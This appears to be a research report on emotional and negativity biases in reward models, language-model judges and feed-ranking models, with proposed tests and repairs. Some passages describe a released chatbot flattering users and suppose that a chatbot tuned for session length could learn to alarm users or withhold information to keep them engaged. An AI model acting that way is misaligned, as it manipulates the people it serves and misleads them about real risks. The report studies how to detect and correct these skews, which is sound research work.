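OpenAI's account does not establish how much the thumbs data contributed. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data, and OpenAI thought each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Before the release, the company had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in small trials seemed to like it.

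### Rewarding people for coming back

A chatbot company may care less about hearts than about retention, meaning whether people keep using the product. Han and colleagues examined how the two are related, counting users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. When the share of a new user's first-day replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

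These differences are small. If 30% of users would otherwise return, an 8% increase in the odds would raise that to about 31.6%. The figures are also correlations. People who already like chatbots may both send more hearts and come back more often, so a chatbot that received more hearts would not necessarily keep more users.

The reward in this experiment did not include retention. Han and colleagues suggest it as a future target but warn that it is hard to model, because it depends on much more than any single reply. If a user returns after a week, the training data does not show which of 50 earlier answers brought them back. A reward model would have to spread the credit across all of them, and it could easily credit a dramatic remark in one answer for the effect of useful advice in another.

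Different measures of engagement could push a chatbot in opposite directions. Tuning on hearts roughly halved the number of follow-up questions and encouraged goodbyes, which would both tend to shorten conversations. A reward for session length would probably do the reverse. The chatbot might learn to end each answer with a question, hold back part of a story, or mention a further symptom worth discussing. A worried user may keep asking questions for longer than a reassured one, so this reward seems the most likely to teach a chatbot to alarm users. A reward for getting users to return the next week might favour reassurance instead, if people avoid a product that makes them anxious.

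Social media gives some reason to doubt that last possibility. Milli and colleagues had predicted that Twitter's algorithm would make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They reasoned that platforms test their algorithms partly for retention, and that pleasant feelings should bring people back. Readers instead reported more of all four emotions. People may return to a feed that upsets them if it also entertains them. This may not apply to chatbots, because a private conversation with one is quite different from a public argument among strangers.

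Engagement can also influence a chatbot without being a training reward. OpenAI runs small trials that compare versions of a model on usage patterns as well as ratings, and it uses the results to help decide which version to release. Han and colleagues recommend using predicted hearts in a similar way, alongside other checks, after finding that the predictions closely matched users' reactions to ten versions of Meta's chatbot. Choosing between versions works like best-of-n selection with a small n. If one version held people's attention by being slightly more dramatic, a company could release it for its good results without having rewarded drama in training.

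## Language models as raters, selectors and retellers

Developers collect preference labels from language models as well as from people. A reward model trained on these labels can inherit the labeling model's preferences, which vary with the task. Language models asked to pick engaging posts choose gloomier ones than average. Some mark down emotional answers heavily when judging responses. When asked how gaining or losing money would feel, most rate the feeling as stronger for a gain than for an equal loss.

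### Preference labels from models

In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human rater. It reads a prompt, two answers and instructions on what makes an answer good, then picks the better answer. Developers can use the resulting preference pairs as they would human ones. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model judges as widely used in evaluation and reward modelling.

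AI feedback, in which a language model judges answers in place of people, weakens the link between human psychology and the reward model. A human negativity bias can reach the labels only indirectly, through the text and any human feedback used to train the judge. The labels take the form of judgments, but a developer could also ask the judge to predict which answer people would click on, and those labels would imitate a measure of attention.

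A model's labels also tend to be more uniform. The preferences of forty contractors partly cancel out, whereas a single model applies the same preferences to the whole dataset. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other formatted with markdown. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A reward model that fitted the human choices would add about 0.28 to an answer's score for formatting, while one that fitted those four models' choices would add between 0.99 and 3.48. The human figure comes from a very small sample, but the example shows how AI feedback could turn a mild human preference into a strong one, and the same could happen with tone.

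*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that language models chose items pitched in model-written prose more often than people did. Tuned models often write with less conflict and surprise than base models, so judges that prefer model-written prose might favour muted answers even if their instructions don't mention tone.

The most direct evidence on emotional tone comes from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), which tested seven language-model judges and eight typed decision models. Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed option instead of writing text. Most are language models adapted for this purpose, so they are built much like reward models.

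The tone test used 150 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten the answers in cheerful, sad, angry and fearful tones. A typical typed decision model picked the clearer answer 99% of the time when both were in their original form. That fell to 42% when the clearer answer had an emotional tone, so the effect of tone outweighed the effect of clarity.

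Lukassen and colleagues did not test reward models, but this result suggests that some automated judges would push a reward model towards flat text. The result pools the four tones, so it does not show whether fearful answers lost more often than cheerful ones. Anger is also odd in a solution to an algebra problem, whereas urgency is not odd in a warning about medicines. The language-model judges released in 2026 were less biased overall than the typed decision models, but the typed decision models cost 37 times less to run, so developers still have a reason to use them.

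Zhou and colleagues call it a bias when something irrelevant to the task changes a judge's verdict, and an error when the judge misreads an answer's quality. By these definitions, marking down an algebra answer for sounding fearful is a bias, but marking down an accurate warning for being frightening could be an error.

### Choosing posts for an audience

Language models also select text that people have written. Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) report in *Polarization by Default* that xAI's language model Grok was ranking the feeds on X (formerly Twitter) by November 2025. To see what such systems favour, they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini on posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit.

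In each trial, a model saw 100 random posts and picked ten. It saw only the text, cut off at 200 characters, with no likes, share counts or authors' names. The researchers ran 100 trials for every combination of model, site and instruction. The six instructions asked for posts that would:

- interest a general audience
- be most popular or go viral
- generate the most engagement, meaning likes, shares and comments
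- be informative and educational
- provoke thought or debate
- simply be ranked, with no stated aim

The researchers then used a classifier to score how polarising each post was, from 0 to 1, and compared the average score of the picked posts with that of the pool. All three models picked more polarising posts on average, by about 0.13, though a few combinations of model, site and instruction showed little or no difference. The effect was about twice as large on X as on Bluesky and Reddit, where posts already averaged about 0.8, which left less room for an increase.

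The researchers measured sentiment with VADER, which scores text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive) by its wording. The table shows how the picks differed from the pool when the instruction asked for engaging posts. It also gives results for toxicity, meaning rude or abusive language, scored from 0 to 1.

| Model | Sentiment, engaging posts | Toxicity, engaging posts | Toxicity, informative posts |
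|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.153 | +0.138 | −0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.134 | +0.120 | −0.101 |
| GPT-4o Mini | −0.027 | +0.028 | −0.055 |

Replacing one fairly positive post (+0.5) with a fairly negative one (−0.5) lowers the average of a ten-post list by 0.1. Claude's shift is therefore equivalent to about three such replacements in every two lists, and GPT-4o Mini's to about one in every four lists. The standard deviation across individual posts is about 0.5, so even Claude's shift is only about 0.3 standard deviations.

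When the models were told to pick informative posts, their picks were slightly more positive than the pool, by 0.027 on average, and all three models switched from favouring toxic posts to avoiding them. A developer who asks a model to pick the more engaging of two answers might therefore get labels that favour hostility, and asking for the more informative answer might reverse that preference.

### Taste or prediction

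A model that picks gloomy posts when asked for engaging ones may be predicting what people will engage with. Someone who hates tabloids can still guess which front page will sell. Twitter's algorithm, which learned from real engagement, also showed people angrier tweets than a chronological feed did.

The models also selected more positive and less polarising posts when asked for popular or viral ones than when asked for posts that would generate engagement. This difference is plausible, since engagement includes angry comments.

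It is less clear that the predictions were right, because the news studies by Talaga and colleagues and by Watson and colleagues point in opposite directions. Pagan and colleagues had no engagement data for the posts, so they could not check whether the models' picks had drawn more engagement.

The instruction with no stated aim comes closer to showing the models' own preferences, because it did not mention an audience. It produced the second-largest shift towards polarising posts, at 0.208, and Gemini's picks were 0.126 more negative than the pool. But the models still had to put the most "relevant" posts first, and they chose more posts about news and social issues and fewer about daily life. On X, the share of posts about news and social issues rose by 35 percentage points. These are probably more polarising and gloomier than posts about daily life, so the models may have preferred serious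 subjects rather than negativity. Comparing posts on the same subject would help to separate these two preferences.

The difference between taste and prediction matters for a reward model because a prediction should change with the question. The leaning towards negative sentiment reversed slightly when the instruction asked for informative posts. The leaning towards polarising posts mostly persisted, and was still 0.149 under that instruction. This leaning therefore looks more like a default preference, which a developer could not easily remove by rewording the judge's instructions.

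### What survives a retelling

Choosing what to keep in a summary is another kind of selection. Psychologists have long studied this in people using a version of the telephone game, in which each person retells a story to the next. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT material from five earlier experiments on people. ChatGPT summarised each text, then summarised that summary, then summarised the second summary. The researchers ran each chain five times and measured how much of each kind of content survived.

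One story was about a girl flying to Australia. Its bad events included sitting near a man with a nasty cold, and its good ones included a move to business class. ChatGPT's summaries kept the negative details more often than the positive ones, by about 12 percentage points. Some details were ambiguous, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her. ChatGPT mostly turned such details into something bad.

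The effect was much larger for threats. In a report on a running shoe, ChatGPT tended to keep the statement that the strap could cause sprained ankles and drop the one that the fabric might smell. Across the experiment, it kept threats about 52 percentage points more often than other statements, while it kept other negative statements only 7 points more often than neutral ones. This may not be a bias, because the report was meant to help a friend who was thinking of buying the product, and an injury matters more than a smell.

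Both people and ChatGPT kept social information, such as a student's affair with a professor, more often than facts about the weather or a missed lecture. People remembered gossip and other social information equally well, but ChatGPT kept more of the gossip. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that ChatGPT may have a stronger bias than people towards emotional social information, perhaps especially when it is negative.

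Most of the change happened in the first summary, so the bias does not depend on a long chain. However, most of the experiments used only one story per comparison. Repeating a chain five times shows that ChatGPT treated that story consistently, but the result could still depend on the wording of a few sentences.

In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) used 116 short stories that people had written to be happy, mildly happy, mildly sad or sad. Human readers' ratings of the emotions stayed very stable across three successive retellings by ChatGPT. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a story written to be happy throughout contains few bad events, so a preference for keeping them would have little effect on its overall mood.

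Longer chains generally made text milder. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 texts through 50 steps with six models. Toxicity quickly fell to almost nothing. Positivity changed little when the models had to rephrase a text without altering its meaning, but rose when they had to continue the text or take inspiration from it. How positive the texts ended up also varied between models.

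Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran chains of 100 steps with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step, the model had to pass on the important parts of a message to another AI agent. After the last step, it rewrote the message for a human reader. In one study, the original messages were five social media posts about the same job change, each expressing a different emotion. A language model then judged which of the five emotions best described the result. The table shows the percentage of chains in which the original emotion was still the main one.

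| Original emotion | After 100 steps | After rewriting for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

These results agree only partly with the 2023 experiments. Anxiety and anger persisted well through the chain, but so did joy, and disgust nearly disappeared. The designs also differed in that good and bad details of the flight story competed for space in the same summary, whereas each of these posts had one main emotion and was passed on separately.

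The high survival rates also don't reflect a loss of intensity, because the judge had to choose one of the five emotions and so still counted a faintly worried message as anxious. In a related study, posts that announced the job change with varying degrees of excitement all became calmer. The most excited one fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale of emotional intensity. When one text combined posts of all five intensities, its strongest emotion fell from 6.85 to 2.51.

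The last column conflicts more clearly with the idea that language models favour bad news. Nearly all of the anxious posts were still anxious after 100 steps between AI agents, but the instruction to share the message with a human then turned more than half of them into hopeful ones. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that mentioning a human reader triggers a trained tendency to equate helpfulness with positivity. They did not test a base model, so this explanation is a guess.

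Human readers may reward some of this flattening. In follow-up surveys, people found the relayed texts more credible and polished than the originals, but less emotionally resonant. The texts differed in much more than tone. Still, if raters value polish over emotional force, their choices could also favour muted text.

### Gains, losses and the influence of training text

People give losses more weight than equal gains when they make decisions. This is called loss aversion, and it is one of the best-known examples of negativity bias. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested whether language models also show loss aversion. They asked nine tuned models to rate how winning or losing amounts between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). The answers are evidence of how the models connect events with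 emotional language, but they do not show that the models feel anything.

The researchers fitted the ratings with a curve:

strength of feeling = β × amount^ρ

The scale β can differ between gains and losses. An exponent ρ below 1 means each extra pound adds less feeling than the one before. When the models rated each outcome in a separate prompt, eight of the nine had a larger β for gains than for losses. The exception, a version of Llama 3.1, rated losses more strongly than gains when the amounts were small, but gains more strongly when they were larger.

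Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gap, rating wins of £6 to £12 at about 50, the top of the scale, but losses of the same size at only about −25. People who had done a similar task rated gains and losses about equally strongly, so the models' ratings differed from people's feelings as well as from their choices.

The gap mostly disappeared when the models chose between a gamble and a sure amount. Researchers measure loss aversion in such choices with λ, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, and a classic estimate for people is 2.25. Someone with that value who otherwise weighs amounts in proportion to their size would risk losing £10 on a coin flip only if they could win at least £22.50. The models' values ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, so the equivalent minimum win ranges from £8.80 to £15.90. The models showed weak loss aversion or none, and no consistent preference for gains.

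Comparing the outcomes seems to explain much of this change. When two of the models also rated all the outcomes in one prompt, the gap disappeared in GPT-5 nano and slightly reversed in Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a second version of the experiment, about share prices, it disappeared in both models.

In AI feedback, a judge can score each answer separately or compare two answers side by side. These results raise the possibility that separate scoring would produce a stronger emotional skew than comparison. Nobody has tested this with chatbot answers, and feelings about small sums of money may be a poor guide to judgments about text.

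Marks and Vollberg consider two explanations for the models' emphasis on gains. Tuning on human preferences favours agreeable, positive language, which could inflate the models' ratings of how good a win feels. Alternatively, the models could have learned the pattern from ordinary writing, in which positive words are more common than negative ones. To separate the two, they looked at a base model, the largest version of Llama 3.1. It rated a £5 gain at about 41 and a £5 loss at about −32, so at least some of the pattern seems to predate human feedback.

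This evidence is preliminary. It comes from 60 runs of the task on a single base model, using an earlier wording of the questions, and the provider withdrew the model before the main experiment. β was larger for gains in 62% of the runs.

Perez and colleagues provide some further evidence that emotional leanings can exist before tuning. They compared base and tuned versions of two models in their retelling chains and found little difference in how toxic or positive the texts eventually became. They suggest developers may already have filtered the base models' training text. The tuned versions did seem to pull texts towards low toxicity more strongly, so tuning may have reinforced an existing leaning.

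Training text could push models toward both positivity and negativity. Acerbi and Stubbersfield also attribute ChatGPT's bias to training text, but they argue that people are more likely to pass on negative and threatening stories, which then become common in the text that models learn from. Both explanations could be right, since people can use more positive words overall and still retell a story about a thief more often than one about a helpful stranger. A model trained on their writing might then describe a win in glowing terms and also keep a theft in a summary.

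Replacing human raters with a language model would not remove a leaning toward negativity and drama. Reward models already keep some of their base models' preferences. If the language model used as a judge had learned the same leaning from similar text, its labels would reinforce that leaning instead of correcting it.

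## How to test a reward model for a negativity or drama skew

A direct test would give a reward model calm and alarmed versions of the same answer and check whether its scores favour the alarmed version more than human judgments do. No published study appears to have done this. But researchers studying related biases have already built most of the tools it needs, and the problems they met show what to avoid.

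### The closest existing tests

Zhou and colleagues came closest with JudgeBiasBench, which tests automated judges for 12 biases. To test for sentiment bias, they took 500 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3-Preference. A language model rewrote both answers in each pair, removing emotional tone from the one people had preferred and adding it to the other. They kept the 397 pairs in which a second model judged that the preferred answer was still better.

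The researchers tested seven reward models. The change of tone made the models switch to the worse answer in 4.7% to 14.9% of the pairs they had originally ranked correctly. Attractive formatting did so in 20.4% to 50.2%, so it misled these models much more often than emotion did.

These figures don't show whether the reward models favored alarm. Zhou and colleagues' example of an emotional answer is cheerful, calling it "wonderful and exciting" that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. They also always added the emotion to the worse answer. A reward model that penalized emotion would seldom switch, so a low figure could mean either that emotion lowered the model's scores or that it had no effect on them.

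Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared emotions in *Justice or Prejudice?*, though they tested chat models prompted to act as judges rather than reward models. They rewrote answers to mathematics and science questions in cheerful, sad, angry and fearful tones. Five of the six judges kept their original verdict in only 65% to 70% of cases, compared with at least 97% when the answers were unchanged. The judges generally preferred unemotional answers. Cheerfulness affected their verdicts least and fear most, though fear, like anger, is out of place in a mathematics answer.

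*DynaCF* (2026) suggests a useful measurement for reward models. It takes the preferred answer in a pair, neutralises surface features such as tone and formatting, and calculates how much the answer's lead over the rejected one changes:

change = |lead before rewriting − lead after rewriting|

Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so the result is the same whether the original tone raised or lowered the answer's score. A test of whether the reward model favors alarm would need to keep the sign.

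### Building the pairs

The two versions in each pair should have the same facts, length and format, and differ in only one respect. Scoring one word at a time can't keep the facts the same, because "fatal" and "harmless" make different claims.

| What differs | Kind of text | Plainer version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | News summary | "The plan passed by seven votes to five." | "Opponents of the plan lost by seven votes to five." |
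| Intensity | Medical advice | "It's worth knowing that a double dose can harm your liver." | "It's terrifying to think that a double dose can harm your liver." |
| Conflict framing | Personal advice | "You and your sister want different venues." | "You and your sister are at war over venues." |
| Stated severity | Safety advice | "A frayed cable is a minor fire risk." | "A frayed cable is a major fire risk." |
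| Intensity | Fiction | "Mara waited on the pier for the late boat." | "Mara paced the pier, sick with dread for the late boat." |

Stated severity is an exception because changing it changes a factual claim, so one version may be wrong. An expert therefore has to decide how serious each danger is before anyone compares the answers. In fiction, the right tone depends on the request. Mara's dread may suit a ghost story but not a bedtime story for a four-year-old.

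A language model can write the pairs, but it often changes more than it was asked to, so *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared two rewrites. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) tested how well that works. The researchers added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o change whether each review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, so comparing originals with rewrites made it look as though the reward model gave reviews lower scores for beginning with a vowel. When the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each review again to restore the original kind of opening, and compared the two rewrites, the effect was close to zero.

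This method assumes that rewriting in either direction makes much the same unwanted changes. That is reasonable for typos but may not be when the rewrites change how alarming the text is. A model asked to make advice more alarming may invent a danger, and one asked to make it less alarming may leave out a real one. The second rewrite would then add to the error instead of cancelling it, so someone would still need to check the facts in every pair.

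Two groups of people should judge the pairs. One group would see both versions and choose the better answer. The other would see a single version with a short list of agreed facts, and say whether its tone was too strong, too weak or about right. The second question matters because people might prefer an alarming answer even when they could see that it exaggerated. According to the inheritance argument, raters have this kind of taste.

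The human judgments would probably cost far more than the pairs. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have 25,000 film reviews rewritten twice.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher builds 400 pairs, each with a calm version and an alarmed one. Half the pairs are about serious matters such as chest pain, and half are about minor ones such as a chipped mug. The figures in this example are invented.

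| Matter | Pairs | Reward model prefers the alarmed version | People prefer the alarmed version | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 200 | 70% | 68% | 2 |
| Minor | 200 | 46% | 20% | 26 |
| All | 400 | 58% | 44% | 14 |

The 95% interval for the reward model's overall rate is approximately

0.58 ± 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 400) ≈ 0.58 ± 0.05

or about 53% to 63%. The Wilson interval, a more exact method that Zhou and colleagues use, gives the same range after rounding. Because the whole interval is above 50%, a researcher who looked only at the average might announce that the reward model has a taste for alarm.

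Splitting the results by seriousness is more useful than averaging them. On serious matters, the reward model almost matches people, who also mostly prefer the alarmed version. It chose the alarmed version in 56 more pairs than people did, and 52 of those pairs were about minor matters. A developer who saw only the average might try to weaken the reward model's preference for alarmed answers about chest pain, where its choices are already close to people's.

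The reward model's figures alone would also hide the skew. It scores the alarmed version higher in fewer than half of the minor cases, which looks like a mild preference for calm, but humans prefer that version in 20% of them.

The average also depends on how many pairs of each kind the researcher includes. If a second researcher used a set in which 90% of the pairs were about minor matters, the same reward model would prefer the alarmed version only 48% of the time overall, and people would prefer it 25% of the time. The first researcher would report a preference for alarm, and the second would report a slight preference for calm.

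The test should also record the size of the score gap between the two versions, since tuning depends on that as well as on which version scores higher. If 80% of people prefer the calm version of a pair, it should score about 1.39 more than the alarmed one. A reward model that scored it only 0.1 higher would rank the pair as most people do but give the policy much less extra reward for calm writing. Measuring the gap requires several human judgments for each pair. It also requires a common scale, because some reward models produce very small scores. ArmoRM, for example, gave scores below 0.2 to nearly all the examples that Reber and colleagues printed. A researcher could set the scale by first fitting each model's scores to ordinary preference pairs.

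Four hundred pairs would not be enough to study each kind of text separately. Dividing them among news, medical and safety advice, personal advice and fiction, with serious and minor cases of each, would leave 50 pairs in each group. The margin of error for each group could be as large as 14 percentage points. Fifty pairs would be enough to detect a gap like the one in the minor cases, but not a difference of a few points.

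### How the test could mislead

Rewriting can change the facts without anyone noticing. In one example from Reber and colleagues, GPT-4o had to make an answer about a criminal justice degree more negative. It changed what the degree is "able" to do into what it is "unable" to do, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. In another, popular vegetables became unpopular ones. The reward model may have penalised these answers for being false rather than negative.

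The model that writes the pairs may also be biased. GPT-4o turned "You feel sick, and you're tired" into a gentler version about feeling under the weather. When asked to make that version negative again, it returned the same gentle wording, and the score did not change. A researcher who trusted the labels would have wrongly concluded that tone did not affect the reward model's score, because both texts in the pair had the same tone.

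Subject to those cautions, the positive rewrite scored higher than the negative one in eight of the ten examples from HH-RLHF. Across several leading reward models, the two-rewrite method also gave larger estimates of sentiment's effect than a simple comparison of positive and negative texts did. Sentiment may therefore affect scores more than the simple comparison suggests, although rewrites that change the facts could also produce this result.

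Filtering out bad pairs can introduce another bias. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to remove pairs in which rewriting seemed to have reversed the order of quality. Ye and colleagues found that language models used as judges often rate emotional text lower. If such a model filtered pairs of alarmed and calm answers by judging which was better, it might remove alarmed answers because of their tone. It would be safer to ask the model only whether the two versions state the same facts.

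A sentiment classifier is a poor way to check that the tone differs, because its score can reflect the subject rather than the tone. "The biopsy found no cancer" is good news, but a classifier may score it as negative because of the word "cancer". Comparing versions of the same answer removes much of this problem if both use the same words for the subject. Human ratings of intensity would be a further check.

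Prompts that ask for harshness, such as requests for a roast or for brutal honesty about a business plan, belong in a separate group. Mixing them with other prompts could make people's general taste for harshness look stronger than it is, as probably happened on Chatbot Arena.

Raters' judgments can also mislead, depending on whether they see one version or both. Raters who see only the alarmed version may assume that the danger justifies its tone. Those who see both will notice the difference in tone more than an ordinary user would, and may mark down alarm that they would have accepted in a single answer. A list of agreed facts helps with the first problem but not the second, so the two groups' judgments may still differ.

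Finally, a test for alarm should cover several base models and several sets of preference data, and report each result separately, because reward models can have opposite biases. Fein and colleagues measured how often five reward models preferred a correct answer to a wrong one when the correct answer was about 170 words long and when it was about 480. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer ones chose it less often when it was long, apparently because their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length. Testing only the older model or only those newer ones would have led to the wrong conclusion about reward models in general.

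### Following a skew from data to outputs

If a reward model scores alarming text higher than people do, the skew could come from its raters or its base model, and the policy may never learn it. Tracing the skew requires measuring the same feature in the human ratings, the base model, the reward model and the policy.

A researcher would first find pairs in the preference data in which one answer sounds more alarmed than the other, and estimate how often raters chose the more alarmed one, controlling for length and the seriousness of the subject. The researcher would then use the matched pairs to measure the reward model's skew. To separate the raters' influence from the base model's, the researcher could train a second reward model on the same base, using data in which the more alarmed answer is preferred in half of the pairs. If both models showed the skew, the raters' preference for alarm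 would be an unlikely cause. Finally, the researcher would tune one policy with each reward model and compare their answers with the untuned policy's answers to the same prompts.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, followed five simple features through the later stages, of which the exclamation mark is the closest to emotion. Two small reward models, GRM and FsfairX, scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. The researchers paired the best and worst answers to each prompt and used these preference pairs to train language models, including Google's Gemma 2, with DPO. In one version, they also subtracted points for length from GRM's scores.

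| Reward model that chose the answers | Preferred answer had more exclamation marks (when the number differed) | Exclamation marks per answer from Gemma 2 after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | – | 0.42 |
| GRM | 67.6% | 0.50 |
| GRM with length penalty | 59.0% | 0.66 |
| FsfairX | 52.0% | 0.24 |

The GRM result fits the inheritance argument, since GRM favoured exclamation marks and Gemma 2 then used more of them. The other results fit it less well. The length penalty weakened the preference in the data, but exclamation marks became even more common in the outputs. FsfairX slightly favoured exclamation marks, yet Gemma 2 used over 40% fewer. The averages may be noisy, and the test questions differed from the training prompts. Even so, a skew in the pairs evidently isn't enough to predict how the policy will write.

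### Repairs and the risk to warnings

The simplest repair is to subtract a fixed amount from the score of every alarmed answer, but this can match people's overall rate while missing their rates for serious and minor matters. Suppose that, in the invented example, the gaps between the two versions' scores follow a logistic distribution with a scale of 1 in each half. Subtracting 0.6 would lower the overall rate from 58% to 44%, the same as people's. But the rate for serious matters would fall from 70% to 56%, below people's 68%, and the rate for minor ones would still be 32%, above their 20%. Subtracting 1.2 would fix the minor cases but lower the rate for serious ones to 41%, so the reward model would usually prefer the calm answer about chest pain, although most people wanted the alarmed one.

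Existing methods are more sophisticated, but researchers have tested them mainly on features that an answer seldom needs. Shinoda and colleagues' method, CIRM (causal intervention for reward models), first finds the neurons whose activity rises or falls most closely with a feature across 500 examples. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, CIRM sets each of those neurons to its median value, which should reduce the feature's influence on the score. Shinoda and colleagues tested it on length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text.

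CIRM altered 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and less than 0.1% in FsfairX, with modest effects. GRM's preference for exclamation marks fell from 67.6% to 61.9%, while FsfairX's rose slightly. Altering either reward model barely changed how often Gemma 2 used exclamation marks after training. Accuracy on RewardBench rose by less than 0.2 percentage points for both reward models. However, the trained chatbots won more comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo in three of four cases, so CIRM may have helped in ways that these measures don't capture.

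Using CIRM on alarm would require a way to measure alarm, which is much harder than counting exclamation marks. In ordinary answers, alarmed language often accompanies real danger, so the method could also suppress neurons that respond to danger. Matched pairs would help because both versions describe the same danger. Most of the neurons CIRM found were in the reward models' early layers, which suggests they detect surface cues. Shinoda and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work for other biases, and suspense that builds over a whole story seems especially difficult.

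*BiasReducer* instead edits the reward head, the final set of weights that turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. For each feature it estimates a direction, C, in which that representation shifts as the feature becomes stronger. It then removes some of the score's dependence on that direction:

new weights = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

Here w is the original set of weights and λ sets the strength of the edit. When λ is 1, the score no longer correlates linearly with the feature in the source data. The seven features, which don't include negativity or alarm, are length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

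The gains were larger than CIRM's, although the two studies used different tests. Averaged over five reward models, accuracy rose by 8.3 percentage points on RM-Bench-Hard, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on part of JudgeBiasBench. That part includes the sentiment pairs, but the published average combines them with other biases. Tuning a small Qwen model with the original reward model lengthened its average answer from 274 words to 331, while tuning with the edited one lengthened it only to 285. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers from the edited version slightly higher for quality and lower for sycophancy.

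Two of these benchmarks could not have revealed an overcorrection. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so a reward model that always chose the shorter one would score 100%. In RM-Bench-Hard, the better answer is always the plainer one. Similarly, if a benchmark for alarm covered only minor matters, a reward model that always chose the answer without a warning would score 100%.

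*BiasReducer* limits the damage by rejecting edits that reduce accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than 2 percentage points, but that may not protect warnings. If urgent warnings decided only 2% of the pairs, an edited model could get every one of them wrong and the edit would still pass. The method also chooses which features to edit partly by how strongly they influence the scores, without using data on which answers people preferred. If alarm were added to its list, it might edit medical scores because they depend heavily on warnings, even though they should.

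Applying the same edit to every answer can change a reward model's scores differently from question to question. Fein and colleagues removed a direction associated with hedging phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but". Afterwards, all five reward models scored plain answers higher on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers higher on those they got wrong. The edit apparently removed a general penalty on hedging that had hidden this more sensible pattern. Something similar might happen with alarm. But this kind of edit did not readily remove sycophancy, perhaps because sycophancy depends on what the user believes as well as on the wording, and whether alarm is warranted also depends on context.

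Retraining can teach the reward model that context more directly. Training on the counterexamples in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* overcorrected for some features because the answer with the added feature always lost. For alarm, the training pairs should include serious cases where the alarmed version wins as well as minor ones where it loses. Relaxing the KL penalty for emotional words, as Krasitskii and colleagues did, lets the policy use emotion more freely but doesn't teach the reward model when emotion is warranted.

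Developers could also use separate standards for fiction and advice, and train or correct a reward model separately for each. Raters would judge whether a story's tone suits the request and whether a warning's tone suits the danger. Nobody appears to have tested this for emotional tone. The nearest evidence is from *BiasReducer*, where choosing a different edit for each dataset beat the best fixed edit on two of three benchmarks and did slightly worse on the third. Those datasets did not separate fiction from advice, so the support is only indirect.

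Separate standards would stop a correction meant for medical advice from making ghost stories dull, but some requests would be hard to sort, such as a teacher's request for a short story that warns teenagers about drink-driving. A larger problem is that advice covers both chest pain and chipped mugs. All 400 pairs in the invented example could be advice, and a single standard for advice would then have the same faults as subtracting a fixed amount. The standard would have to depend on how serious the problem is, so the reward model, or another system, would have to classify severity correctly. If it classified a heart attack as indigestion, it would penalise the warning the user most needed.
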